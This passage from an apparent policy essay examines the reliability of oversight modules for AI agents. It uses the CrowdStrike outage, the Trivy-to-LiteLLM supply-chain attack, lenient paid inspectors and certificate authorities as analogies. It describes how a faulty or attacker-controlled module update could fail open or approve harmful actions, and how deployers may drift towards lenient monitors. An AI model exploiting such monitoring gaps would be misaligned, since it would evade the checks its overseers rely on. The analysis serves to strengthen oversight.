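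5. The next time Windows notified the sensor of this kind of communication, the sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist. It read memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike has since added two checks, either of which would have prevented the crash. One confirms that the two counts match, and the other stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list.

An agent's oversight module could contain a similar mistake, such as a policy that reads a field the host never supplies. The host would then get no valid verdict and would fail open or closed, depending on its settings. Windows could do neither in 2024, because the module's failure crashed the host too.

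### Why it spread at once and took days to repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to *The 21st Field* (Tokar, 2026). Those 78 minutes were long enough to cause harm because the company didn't release pattern files in stages. Customers could delay new sensor versions, but not new pattern files. Microsoft certifies a sensor by testing it with the pattern files that exist at the time, so its certification didn't cover the new file.

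If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped when they crashed, the outage would have hit about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have waited longer for protection against a new kind of attack, which is the main argument against releasing updates in stages.

Withdrawing the file didn't fix computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup to catch malware that runs before ordinary programs. An affected computer could therefore crash again each time it started, before it could download the corrected file. Technicians had to start many machines in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

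### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source product from the company Aqua Security. Developers often run it automatically on their own software before each release. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) give this sequence:

1. In late February 2026 attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's build system and obtained a credential.
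2. On 1 March Trivy's developers disclosed the break-in and replaced their credentials, but missed some.
3. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The developers contained it in about three hours.
4. On 22 March the attackers, who had got back in, published two more malicious versions.
5. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, they published the first of two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

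LiteLLM's own security check linked the two projects. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that their release system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. The scan ran in an environment that also held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They believe a malicious copy of Trivy stole those credentials during a scan.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM collected passwords and cloud keys from the computers they were installed on. Some of the people affected had not chosen LiteLLM themselves; an agent framework or another tool had installed it for them. Customers who ran the company's official packaged version were safe because it specified exact versions of the software it depended on.

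LiteLLM says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry that distributed them, puts the exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The registry's figure is more plausible, because at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads across all versions. The number of victims is unknown, because automated systems may download the same package many times.

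The malicious version of Trivy also ran its normal scans, so users got the results they expected. A conformance test that checked only an oversight module's verdicts would miss a compromise like this.

### Deep access and sudden updates

CrowdStrike's driver ran in the kernel because an ordinary program has trouble stopping malware that starts before it does. LiteLLM, by contrast, could have removed the Trivy scanner's access to its credentials for publishing software without weakening the scan. It has since begun running security scans and releases in separate environments.

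What a bad update to an agent's oversight module could do depends mostly on where the module runs:

| Where the module runs | If the update is faulty | If an attacker controls the update |
|---|---|---|
| In the operating system's kernel | The computer may crash | The attacker may control the computer |
| Inside the agent's own program | The agent may crash | The attacker may get the agent's passwords and data |
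| On the vendor's server | The host may get no verdicts | The attacker can read what the host sends and approve harmful actions |

Staged updates work best against faults that people notice quickly, such as crashes, but theft is harder to notice. PyPI recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release, so that researchers have time to find malicious ones. A three-day wait would have protected LiteLLM's users, since the registry isolated both malicious versions within hours. As with pinned browser extensions, urgent fixes need an exception to the wait.

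Waiting to update would not have protected all of Trivy's users, because the attackers also changed what existing version labels pointed to. A company that had deliberately stayed on an old version could still receive malicious code. Aqua Security recommends identifying code by a cryptographic fingerprint, which changes whenever the code does. Its commercial product was not affected because it is built on separate systems and uses a copy of Trivy that lags behind the public one.

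Customers can't take these precautions with a module that runs on the vendor's server, so they depend on the vendor's security, which failed in the Cyberhaven case.

### Spreading and stacking with bad updates

The effect of having many vendors on the harm from bad updates depends on whether companies divide themselves among the vendors or each use several at once. Suppose 100 companies each run an agent, and each oversight vendor has a 2% chance per year of releasing an update that harms all its customers. The 2% is invented, and the example assumes the vendors' accidents are independent.

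| Arrangement | Companies harmed by one bad update | A given company's yearly risk | Chance of at least one incident in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use the same vendor | 100 | 2% | 2% |
| Ten vendors, one per company | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Ten vendors, three per company | 30 | 5.9% | 18% |
| All use the same three vendors | 100 | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Spreading companies across vendors makes these incidents more frequent but smaller, as it does with missed attacks. In this example, each incident affects 10 companies instead of 100, and an individual company's risk stays the same. If each company then uses three vendors at once, its risk nearly triples, because any of the three can cause the harm.

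Stacking modules may still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, where two modules each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are correlated at 0.5, adding the second cut the share missed to 5.5%. It would also add about two percentage points to the yearly risk of a bad update. If a bad update does as much damage as one missed attack, the second module reduces expected damage for a company that faces more than about one attack every two years. If a bad update does ten times as much damage, that takes more than four attacks a year.

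Assuming that the vendors are independent is optimistic. If five of the ten vendors sent their checks through the same gateway, a single compromise of that gateway could harm 50 companies, however different the five products were. But a deployer can limit the damage each extra vendor can do. CloudAV ran each of its ten antivirus engines in a separate virtual machine, which would normally keep a crash in one from stopping the others.

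### The monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (Geer and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known argument for using a variety of software. Written by seven security specialists, it compared the world's computers to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. More than nine in ten desktop computers then ran Windows, so a worm that exploited one flaw could spread from each machine to almost any other. The paper also argued that Microsoft kept customers from leaving by tying its products tightly together, and that this made the software more complex and harder to secure. It proposed, among other remedies, requiring Microsoft to publish its interfaces so that other companies' products could replace parts of its software. A trade group whose members included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, which is a reason for some caution but doesn't make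 the argument wrong.

Diversity also has drawbacks. A company with two operating systems has to learn, configure and repair both, and an attacker who needs only one way in can use a flaw in either. A dominant vendor may also be able to afford better testing than ten small ones. Suppose the single large vendor in the example above had a 1% chance of a bad update each year, and each small vendor had a 4% chance. The large vendor would harm an average of one company a year, and the small vendors together would harm four. But the large vendor would harm all 100 companies in the same year once a century on average, which the small vendors would almost never do.

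Having more small failures may still be better than having one large one if the victims can cover for one another. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to another hospital, but not if every hospital's computers fail at once.

The CrowdStrike outage supports the monoculture argument in one respect, since CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that Linux and macOS computers were unaffected. But the 8.5 million machines that crashed were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, and the rest kept working because they didn't run the faulty product. The outage was so disruptive because many of the large organisations that run critical services had bought that product. A regulator that looked only at CrowdStrike's share of all Windows machines would have missed this concentration. The equivalent for agents would be to ask which modules, and which components inside them, most banks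 or hospitals depend on.

*Bob and Alice in Kernel Land Part 2* counts at least 1,152 Windows kernel drivers for endpoint security (protection for individual computers) from 637 vendors. This variety limited how many machines any one vendor could crash, but it also meant hundreds of companies had code that could crash someone's computer.

### What Microsoft required of security vendors

Microsoft met security vendors and government officials in September 2024 to discuss how to prevent another such outage. It then tightened the rules of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for antivirus vendors. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), vendors must now:

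- release updates gradually, to one group of computers after another
- monitor the results to limit any damage
- test their procedures for responding to an incident.

The announcement doesn't specify how small the first group must be or how long a vendor must wait before continuing.

Vendors have a strong reason to comply. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says that since 1 April 2025, vendors have had to meet the new requirements to keep their signing rights for antivirus drivers. Windows normally refuses to load a kernel driver without a valid signature, so a vendor that lost those rights would have trouble releasing new drivers. CrowdStrike says it has met all the new standards.

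Microsoft also tried to speed up recovery with a feature called quick machine recovery, released in August 2025, which lets it send repairs to computers that can't start. It was on by default for home users, but companies had to enable it. The organisations hit hardest in 2024 would therefore have benefited only if an administrator had turned it on beforehand.

### Moving partly out of the kernel

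Microsoft's most ambitious change is the Windows endpoint security platform, which became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. It lets a security product run as an ordinary program and have Windows report or block actions such as a program starting or a file changing. If the product crashes, Windows should keep running, though probably with less protection until the product recovers. The platform also includes ways to restore a computer when a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

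Eight companies have announced products that will use it, according to Microsoft's *What's next*:

| Product | Planned release |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender Antivirus Free, Sophos Endpoint | Late 2026 |
| CrowdStrike Falcon, ESET Endpoint Protection | Early 2027 |
| Microsoft Defender | Early 2027, as a preview |
| SentinelOne Singularity, Trellix EDRF, TrendAI Vision One | First half of 2027 |

These products won't leave the kernel entirely. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a partial move, and Microsoft still supports other companies' kernel drivers. In 2024 CrowdStrike argued that Windows needed significant work before a strong security product could work without a kernel driver. It now says the new platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" its customers already have. A fault in the part of Falcon that remains in the kernel could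 still crash a computer.

Vendors have mostly welcomed the programme in public. Bitdefender calls the platform an alternative foundation outside the kernel, and ESET says it has been giving Microsoft detailed feedback to ensure that customers lose no security or performance. But these statements appear in Microsoft's own announcements, where harsh criticism is unlikely. ThreatDown's *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* warns that less kernel access could make it harder for vendors to protect computers.

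Another concern is that Microsoft, which sells Defender, is setting rules for its competitors. A critic quoted in BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* sees the initiative as strategic positioning and says Microsoft is using the mistake of one outlier, CrowdStrike, against everyone else. David Weston, then the Microsoft executive in charge of Windows security, acknowledged the competition in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment*, but described the company as a caretaker of the whole Windows ecosystem. Microsoft involved the large vendors in designing the platform and plans to move Defender onto it too, which is some evidence of good faith. That evidence would be more convincing if Defender had no access to Windows that its rivals lack.

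The platform also gives security products a new shared component. *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026) examined the platform's code and found that it is a Microsoft kernel driver that runs rules uploaded by those products. One faulty version of this driver could crash computers running any of eight different products. Microsoft can already cause such crashes with a faulty Windows update, so the driver probably adds less danger than it removes by replacing the vendors' own drivers. Still, a company that buys from two vendors so that they won't both fail at once would have to remember that both now depend on the same driver.

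## Inspectors chosen and paid by the inspected

The weakest-choice prediction is that buyers who must have an inspector will drift towards a lenient one. Economists have tested it in markets where car owners, factories, websites and bond issuers choose and pay their own inspectors. It holds up well for cars and factories, but the evidence on credit ratings is disputed. In one market, a new inspector was stricter than the established one.

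### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private businesses, such as repair shops and dealers, to do them. The owner of a failing car has to pay for repairs, while other people breathe most of the pollution. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price. Many also repair cars, which earns them far more than testing. A station that fails a car risks losing that business, because the owner is 11% less likely to come back the next year.

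*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. It measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. It compared pass rates, adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and the area.

Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Only about 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to roughly one failure in 80 becoming a pass. The increase associated with the first rival was about three times this average. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no station had had a rival within two blocks.

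The details suggest cheating, although cars near clusters of stations might be cleaner. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, which also resets some of the car's self-checks. The rules allow two incomplete self-checks for cars built before 2001 but only one for newer cars, so erasing the codes works better on older cars.

| Group | Change in pass rate with each extra rival |
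|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | up 0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | about zero |
| Stations in their first year | up 0.29 points |
| Established stations | up 0.07 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch stations less | no significant change |
| Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles | no increase |

The last row covers 442 stations where cities, universities and utilities inspect their own vehicles, so they have no customers to lose. With no rivals nearby, these stations passed about four percentage points fewer cars than comparable public stations. The comparison isn't clean, because fleet vehicles may be in worse condition, but it is a reason not to assume that an outside inspector is always stricter than an internal one.

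Competition mainly reduced the share of strict stations. Of the stations that never had a rival within two blocks, 10.9% were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of those that had one. The share of very lenient stations was slightly higher where there was competition, but that difference could be due to chance.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, since stations don't choose their locations at random. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, examined 22.5 million roadworthiness tests in Sweden, where the government had designed the market to discourage rule-breaking. They used methods meant to separate the effect of competition from other differences between places, and still found that stations in highly competitive areas were more lenient.

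New York also policed its stations: in 2010 it made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Earlier studies of an older kind of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that stations passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. If the newer test is nearly as easy to cheat, much of the leniency exists whether or not a station has competitors nearby.

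### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm can't serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for false reports.

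These safeguards didn't work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported 7% of factories over the legal limit for fine-particle air pollution, but the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of the factories as just under the limit, which made them look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

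The price of an audit also suggests that many auditors skipped measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. They randomly selected about half of them for a two-year reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
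2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fund paid accurate auditors more: 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the reform didn't work by attracting more honest auditors.

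In response, the factories' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, although a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts came mostly from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. An accurate oversight module could have an equally uneven effect if it only reports problems and the deployer acts on only the worst ones.

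The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in the reform group got the whole package and there were too few factories to test the parts separately. The parts also depend on each other. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing a better job. With rechecks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that factories would hire them again.

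Accuracy pay started a year later than the rest of the reform, which gives some evidence about its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for existing trends. But it began for the whole reform group at once, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the engineers doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

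### A seal of approval for untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. The seal was supposed to show visitors that a site was safe to deal with.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked this on about half a million popular websites, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

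| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter rival | 287 | 1.0% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman adjusted for popularity and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. An email address given to one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, received 485 emails a week from many senders. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with other companies.

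An easily obtained seal attracts the sites that visitors ought to avoid, because a dubious site may gain a lot from it while a well-known shop gains little. The pattern therefore doesn't mean that the seal made websites worse. The share of TRUSTe-certified sites that SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which tested for some things that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as sending too much email. A site could therefore follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. That is a fair defence of TRUSTe's honesty, but it doesn't help a visitor who takes the seal as a general sign of safety.

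BBBOnLine's better result could be chance, since it rests on three untrustworthy sites out of 287. The history of its privacy seal is stronger evidence. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, built up a backlog and issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

### Credit ratings and a third agency

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings, and investors use them for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the market. Between 1997 and 2007, a competitor, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from under a tenth to about a third.

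*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch's market share grew by different amounts. Where it grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became a poorer guide to bond prices. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies with a low ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a high ("investment grade") rating, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

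One possible explanation is that competition gave the older agencies less to lose. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $10 million by inflating its ratings, with a 5% chance that investors find out and the agency loses its future profits. If those profits are worth $300 million, the expected loss is $15 million, which is more than the agency would gain. If a new rival reduces them to $100 million, the expected loss falls to $5 million, and the agency makes more money by inflating its ratings. Another possibility is that companies shopped around for the agency that would give them the highest rating.

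Fitch might have grown fastest where companies were hard to assess, which would also make ratings look worse. Becker and Milbourn tested this and found that accounting figures predicted defaults as well as ever in those industries. But Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the corporate bond market in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and disagreed with Becker and Milbourn's conclusion. After also adjusting for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

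The effect of competition may also depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

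### A new competitor with stricter standards

Insurance companies get ratings too, because customers want to know whether their insurer will be able to pay claims. A.M. Best was the only agency rating American insurers until S&P entered the market. *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2011) explains why a newcomer in this position would set stricter standards than the established agency.

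A single agency tends to give the same grade to insurers of varying quality. Suppose five of the ten insurers in a grade have a 1% chance of failing and the other five have a 3% chance. Customers who know only the grade treat all ten as having a 2% chance. The five safer insurers would therefore pay for a second rating from an agency strict enough to reject the other five, so a new agency can win business by being strict.

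A private inspector can also be stricter than the government, even when the companies it inspects pay for the inspection. Insurers pay for their ratings, as bond issuers do. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, found that the rating agency A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than American regulators' capital rules did, and that its ratings gave insurers a lasting reason to manage that risk better.

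### When competition lowers strictness

Competition is most likely to make inspectors lenient when four things are true:

1. The inspected party chooses the inspector and can easily switch.
2. It also pays, for the inspection or for other work such as repairs, so the inspector loses money when it leaves.
3. Other people bear most of the harm when the inspector misses something.
4. Those people can't tell a strict inspector from a lenient one, so they don't reward anyone for hiring a strict one.

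When inspectors have more rivals, their clients can switch more easily, so strict inspectors stand to lose more business. More competition can have the opposite effect where people can recognise strictness and care about it, as insurance customers presumably do.

| Market | Who chooses and pays | Who bears most of the harm | Who can judge the inspector | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Car owner | People who breathe the air | The state, through occasional checks | More passes where there are more rivals |
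| Gujarat, old system | Factory | People affected by the pollution | Hardly anyone | False reports in 29% of readings |
| Gujarat, reform | Researchers choose, a central fund pays | People affected by the pollution | Engineers, through regular rechecks | False reports in about 5% |
| Trust seals | Website | Visitors | Few visitors | Certified sites worse than others |
| Corporate bond ratings | Bond issuer | Investors | Investors, often years later | Disputed |
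| Insurers' ratings | Insurer | Policyholders | Insurance customers, to some extent | Stricter newcomer |

Letting inspectors compete on price doesn't solve the problem. Bennett and colleagues suggest that New York's fixed prices may have pushed stations to compete through leniency instead. But Gujarat's auditors could set their own prices, and competition drove those prices below the cost of doing the work.

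### Whose harm does the module prevent?

A company that runs an agent is in a similar position to the factory, because it chooses the oversight module, pays for it and can replace it. Whether the company wants a strict module depends largely on who would suffer if the module missed a problem.

If an agent leaks its company's trade secrets, the company bears most of the harm. It therefore has every reason to want a good module, and its main difficulty is that it can't tell which modules are good (the "market for lemons" problem). But if a sales agent sends thousands of misleading messages to strangers, or overloads a small firm's website while collecting prices, the company may never hear about it, and a module that stopped the agent would reduce the company's sales.

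Let h be the extra harm that a strict module prevents each year compared with a lenient one, and c the extra cost to the deployer in fees, delays and wrongful blocks. If the deployer would bear a share s of the harm, it gains from the strict module only when

s·h > c, or s > c/h

For example, suppose the strict module prevents $100,000 more harm a year and costs the deployer $30,000 more:

| Share of the harm the deployer would bear | Deployer's gain from the strict module | Gain to everyone together |
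|---|---|---|
| 100% | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| 10% | –$20,000 | $70,000 |

A deployer that bears less than 30% of the harm is better off with the lenient module, even though the strict one is clearly worth having. If the deployer can't measure miss rates, it might believe that the strict module prevents only half as much harm as it really does. It would then need to bear at least 60% of the harm before buying the strict module.

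Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity increase the deployer's share. When the agent in the earlier example emails a customer's order history to an attacker, the customer suffers first, but she may complain, sue or leave. Strangers can't do any of these things if they can't tell which company's agent harmed them.

A company that buys a strict module to guard its own data may also protect outsiders, because one module often does both. But the company can adjust the module's policies. It could set even a highly rated module to block anything that looks like a trade secret but only log a warning when its agent misleads a stranger.

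If a deployer buys a module only because it is required, how carefully the module is checked depends largely on who requires it. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes loses money if the module is poor, so it has a reason to check the module, at least for the kinds of harm it covers. An auditor whom the deployer chooses and pays has less reason to look closely, as happened in Gujarat.

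Parts of the Gujarat reform could work for agents. A regulator or an insurer could assign testers to modules at random and pay them itself. The testers could plant harmful requests without warning and compare what the module caught with what the vendor had promised. Assigning the modules themselves at random would be awkward, because a module has to fit the deployer's host and rules. Website owners choose and pay the issuers of their security certificates, as deployers do with modules, but browsers can reject an issuer.

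None of these studies looked at AI agents, and it isn't clear whether any study has observed deployers choosing lenient modules. The situation is similar enough to emissions testing to be worrying, but some deployers may care more about their reputations than car owners do, or face greater legal risk.

Researchers could borrow the New York design, because some hosts work with only one or two outside vendors and others with dozens. They could send the same planted attacks to agents on both kinds of host and compare how many the modules block. Companies that build their own modules would be the equivalent of the fleet stations, since they have no vendor afraid of losing their business. If vendors' modules blocked fewer attacks on hosts with more vendors, and the companies' own modules did not, competition would be a likely cause.

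## Web certificate authorities and the rules set by browsers

Websites choose and pay the certificate authorities that vouch for their identity, much as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. But browser makers decide which authorities to accept. Since 2011, browser makers have tightened their rules and expelled several authorities, including one of the largest.

### What a certificate authority does

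Someone who controls a Wi-Fi network could send a visitor to a copy of her bank's website and collect her password. Certificates are meant to prevent this. A certificate ties a website's address to a cryptographic key, and the company that issues it is a certificate authority, or issuer. The process has five steps:

1. The website's operator creates two matching keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one.
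2. It sends the public key to an issuer and proves that it controls the address, for example by placing a code from the issuer on the site.
3. The issuer puts the address and the public key in a certificate and signs it with the issuer's own private key.
4. When someone visits the site, her browser checks that the signature leads back to an issuer on the browser's list, known as a root store.
5. The browser uses the site's public key to set up an encrypted connection, which only the holder of the matching private key can complete.

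According to MK's *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*, roughly a hundred organisations are on every major browser's list of trusted issuers. Any of them can issue a certificate for any website, and the browser has no record of which issuer the site uses. An attacker who gets a false certificate for a bank from the most careless issuer can therefore impersonate the bank, however careful the bank's own issuer is.

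If each of 100 issuers independently has a 1% chance per year of falling under an attacker's control, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 63.4%. If the bank switches to an issuer that attackers can never break into, that chance drops to 63.0%. The 1% is invented, but the bank would gain very little from a better issuer at any plausible rate.

A browser accepts a website's certificate if any one issuer it trusts has approved it, so each additional issuer gives attackers another opportunity to obtain a fraudulent certificate. Stacked oversight modules usually work the opposite way, because any one of them can block an action.

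### DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch issuer that all the major browsers accepted. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed what happened:

1. On 17 June the intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers, and by 1 July had reached the part of the network that held the certificate-issuing servers.
2. On 10 July the intruder issued the first false certificate.
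3. On 19 July DigiNotar detected the break-in. It revoked the false certificates it knew about and hired a security firm, and by the end of the month it believed that it had contained the problem.
4. It had missed a certificate that covered Google's addresses. For weeks, someone used this to intercept traffic between Google and its users.
5. On 28 August someone posted the certificate's contents publicly.

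The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that there could be more. Some were for Facebook, the CIA and Microsoft's update service. The false Google certificate reached users at 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of users is uncertain because several people can share one address. The attacker may have read these users' email and collected their passwords, although neither they nor Google had chosen DigiNotar.

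DigiNotar had passed its regular audits, although it had not installed 30 critical software updates and had no antivirus protection on its servers. The intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the compromised servers, so nobody could compile a complete list of the false certificates. The major browsers rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, including genuine ones that the Dutch government used for online services. DigiNotar soon went bankrupt.

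### Why buyers did not reward careful issuers

Certificates of the same type are perfect substitutes, and a buyer can't tell how secure an issuer is, so it seems the cheapest certificate should win. Some researchers blamed a price war for DigiNotar's poor security.

Prices from 2013 don't fit that explanation. Verisign charged about $1,000 for the most thoroughly checked type of certificate and had 63% of the market, while GoDaddy charged $100 and had 5%. For the most basic type, a $149 certificate from one of Symantec's brands far outsold one that cost $16. Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo had issued about three-quarters of the certificates in use on the public web.

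Buyers had sensible reasons to pay more for certificates from the leading issuers, which offered tools for managing large numbers of certificates and scanned customers' websites for malware. A company could also more easily defend its choice of a well-known issuer if shareholders or regulators asked questions after a breach. None of this showed that the issuer was secure, and attackers had broken into three of the four market leaders within a few years.

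Large issuers were attractive partly because they were hard for browsers to remove. In March 2013, 26% of all valid website certificates had been signed with a single GoDaddy certificate. A browser that rejected it would have shown warnings on a quarter of secure websites. An intruder broke into Comodo in March 2011, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found the same intruder's signature at DigiNotar, but browsers removed only DigiNotar.

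Many buyers paid ten times as much as they had to, which is evidence against the simplest form of the weakest-choice prediction. But they were paying for convenience and for protection if something went wrong, so an issuer still had little to gain from being more secure than its rivals. Oversight vendors could be in the same position if large companies buy mainly from vendors their boards recognise.

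### Minimum requirements and permitted issuers

If every website depends on the worst issuer, the obvious fix is to improve that issuer. Issuers and browser makers agree on Baseline Requirements through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. These cover, for example, how an issuer must check that a customer controls a web address and how it must protect its keys.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every issuer that Chrome accepts to follow the Baseline Requirements, and adds rules of its own. Issuers must have a full audit every year and report every failure to follow the rules, however harmless it seems, on Mozilla's public bug tracker. In July 2026, for instance, the Chrome Root Program told the Spanish issuer Firmaprofesional that it had broken the policy by not reserving some of its signing certificates for websites. Firmaprofesional's competitors and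 customers can read its incident report on the tracker (Mozilla, 2026).

A second repair lets a website's owner choose which issuers may certify the site. The owner lists the permitted issuers in a public record in the internet's address directory. Since 2017, all issuers have had to check this record before issuing a certificate. If a fraudster asks issuer B for a certificate for a bank that permits only issuer A, B must refuse.

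The record prevents mistakes by issuers that follow the rules. It wouldn't have stopped the DigiNotar intruder, who controlled the issuing servers and could have skipped the check. Browsers don't check the record themselves.

### Public logs of every certificate

The third repair, Certificate Transparency, makes false certificates hard to hide:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends a draft to a public log. Google, Cloudflare and others run these logs, which accept new entries but don't allow anyone to change old ones.
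2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry.
3. The issuer includes timestamps from the logs with the certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks them.
5. The website's owner, or a service it hires, watches the logs for certificates in its name.

With this system, the false Google certificate would either have failed in the browser or appeared in a log where Google could find it. An attacker could still use a logged certificate before anyone noticed the entry, but it would be much harder to keep using it for weeks.

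Google (2015) argued for certificate logs after CNNIC, China's internet registry, gave its signing powers to an organisation unfit to hold them. Since 15 June 2026, Chrome's policy has required issuers to log a draft of every certificate before issuing it. Previously the policy only recommended logging, although Chrome already warned users about certificates that weren't in a log.

Logs also let outsiders check an issuer's work without its cooperation. Anyone can search them for certificates that break the rules, so browser makers no longer have to rely on an auditor whom the issuer pays.

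### Removing an issuer without breaking the web

Browser makers eventually found a way to remove large issuers too, by doing it gradually:

| Issuer | Decision | Main reason | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 2011 | Break-in and false certificates | Rejected at once |
| Symantec | 2017 | Let others issue certificates without proper oversight | Rejected in stages |
| Entrust | 2024 | Six years of broken rules and promises | Accepted until they expired |
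| Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock | 2025 | Repeated failures over the previous year | Accepted until they expired |

Symantec was the largest commercial certificate issuer, with brands including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla discussion list pointed out some questionable certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that the investigation that followed found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates and had known for some time that their security was deficient.

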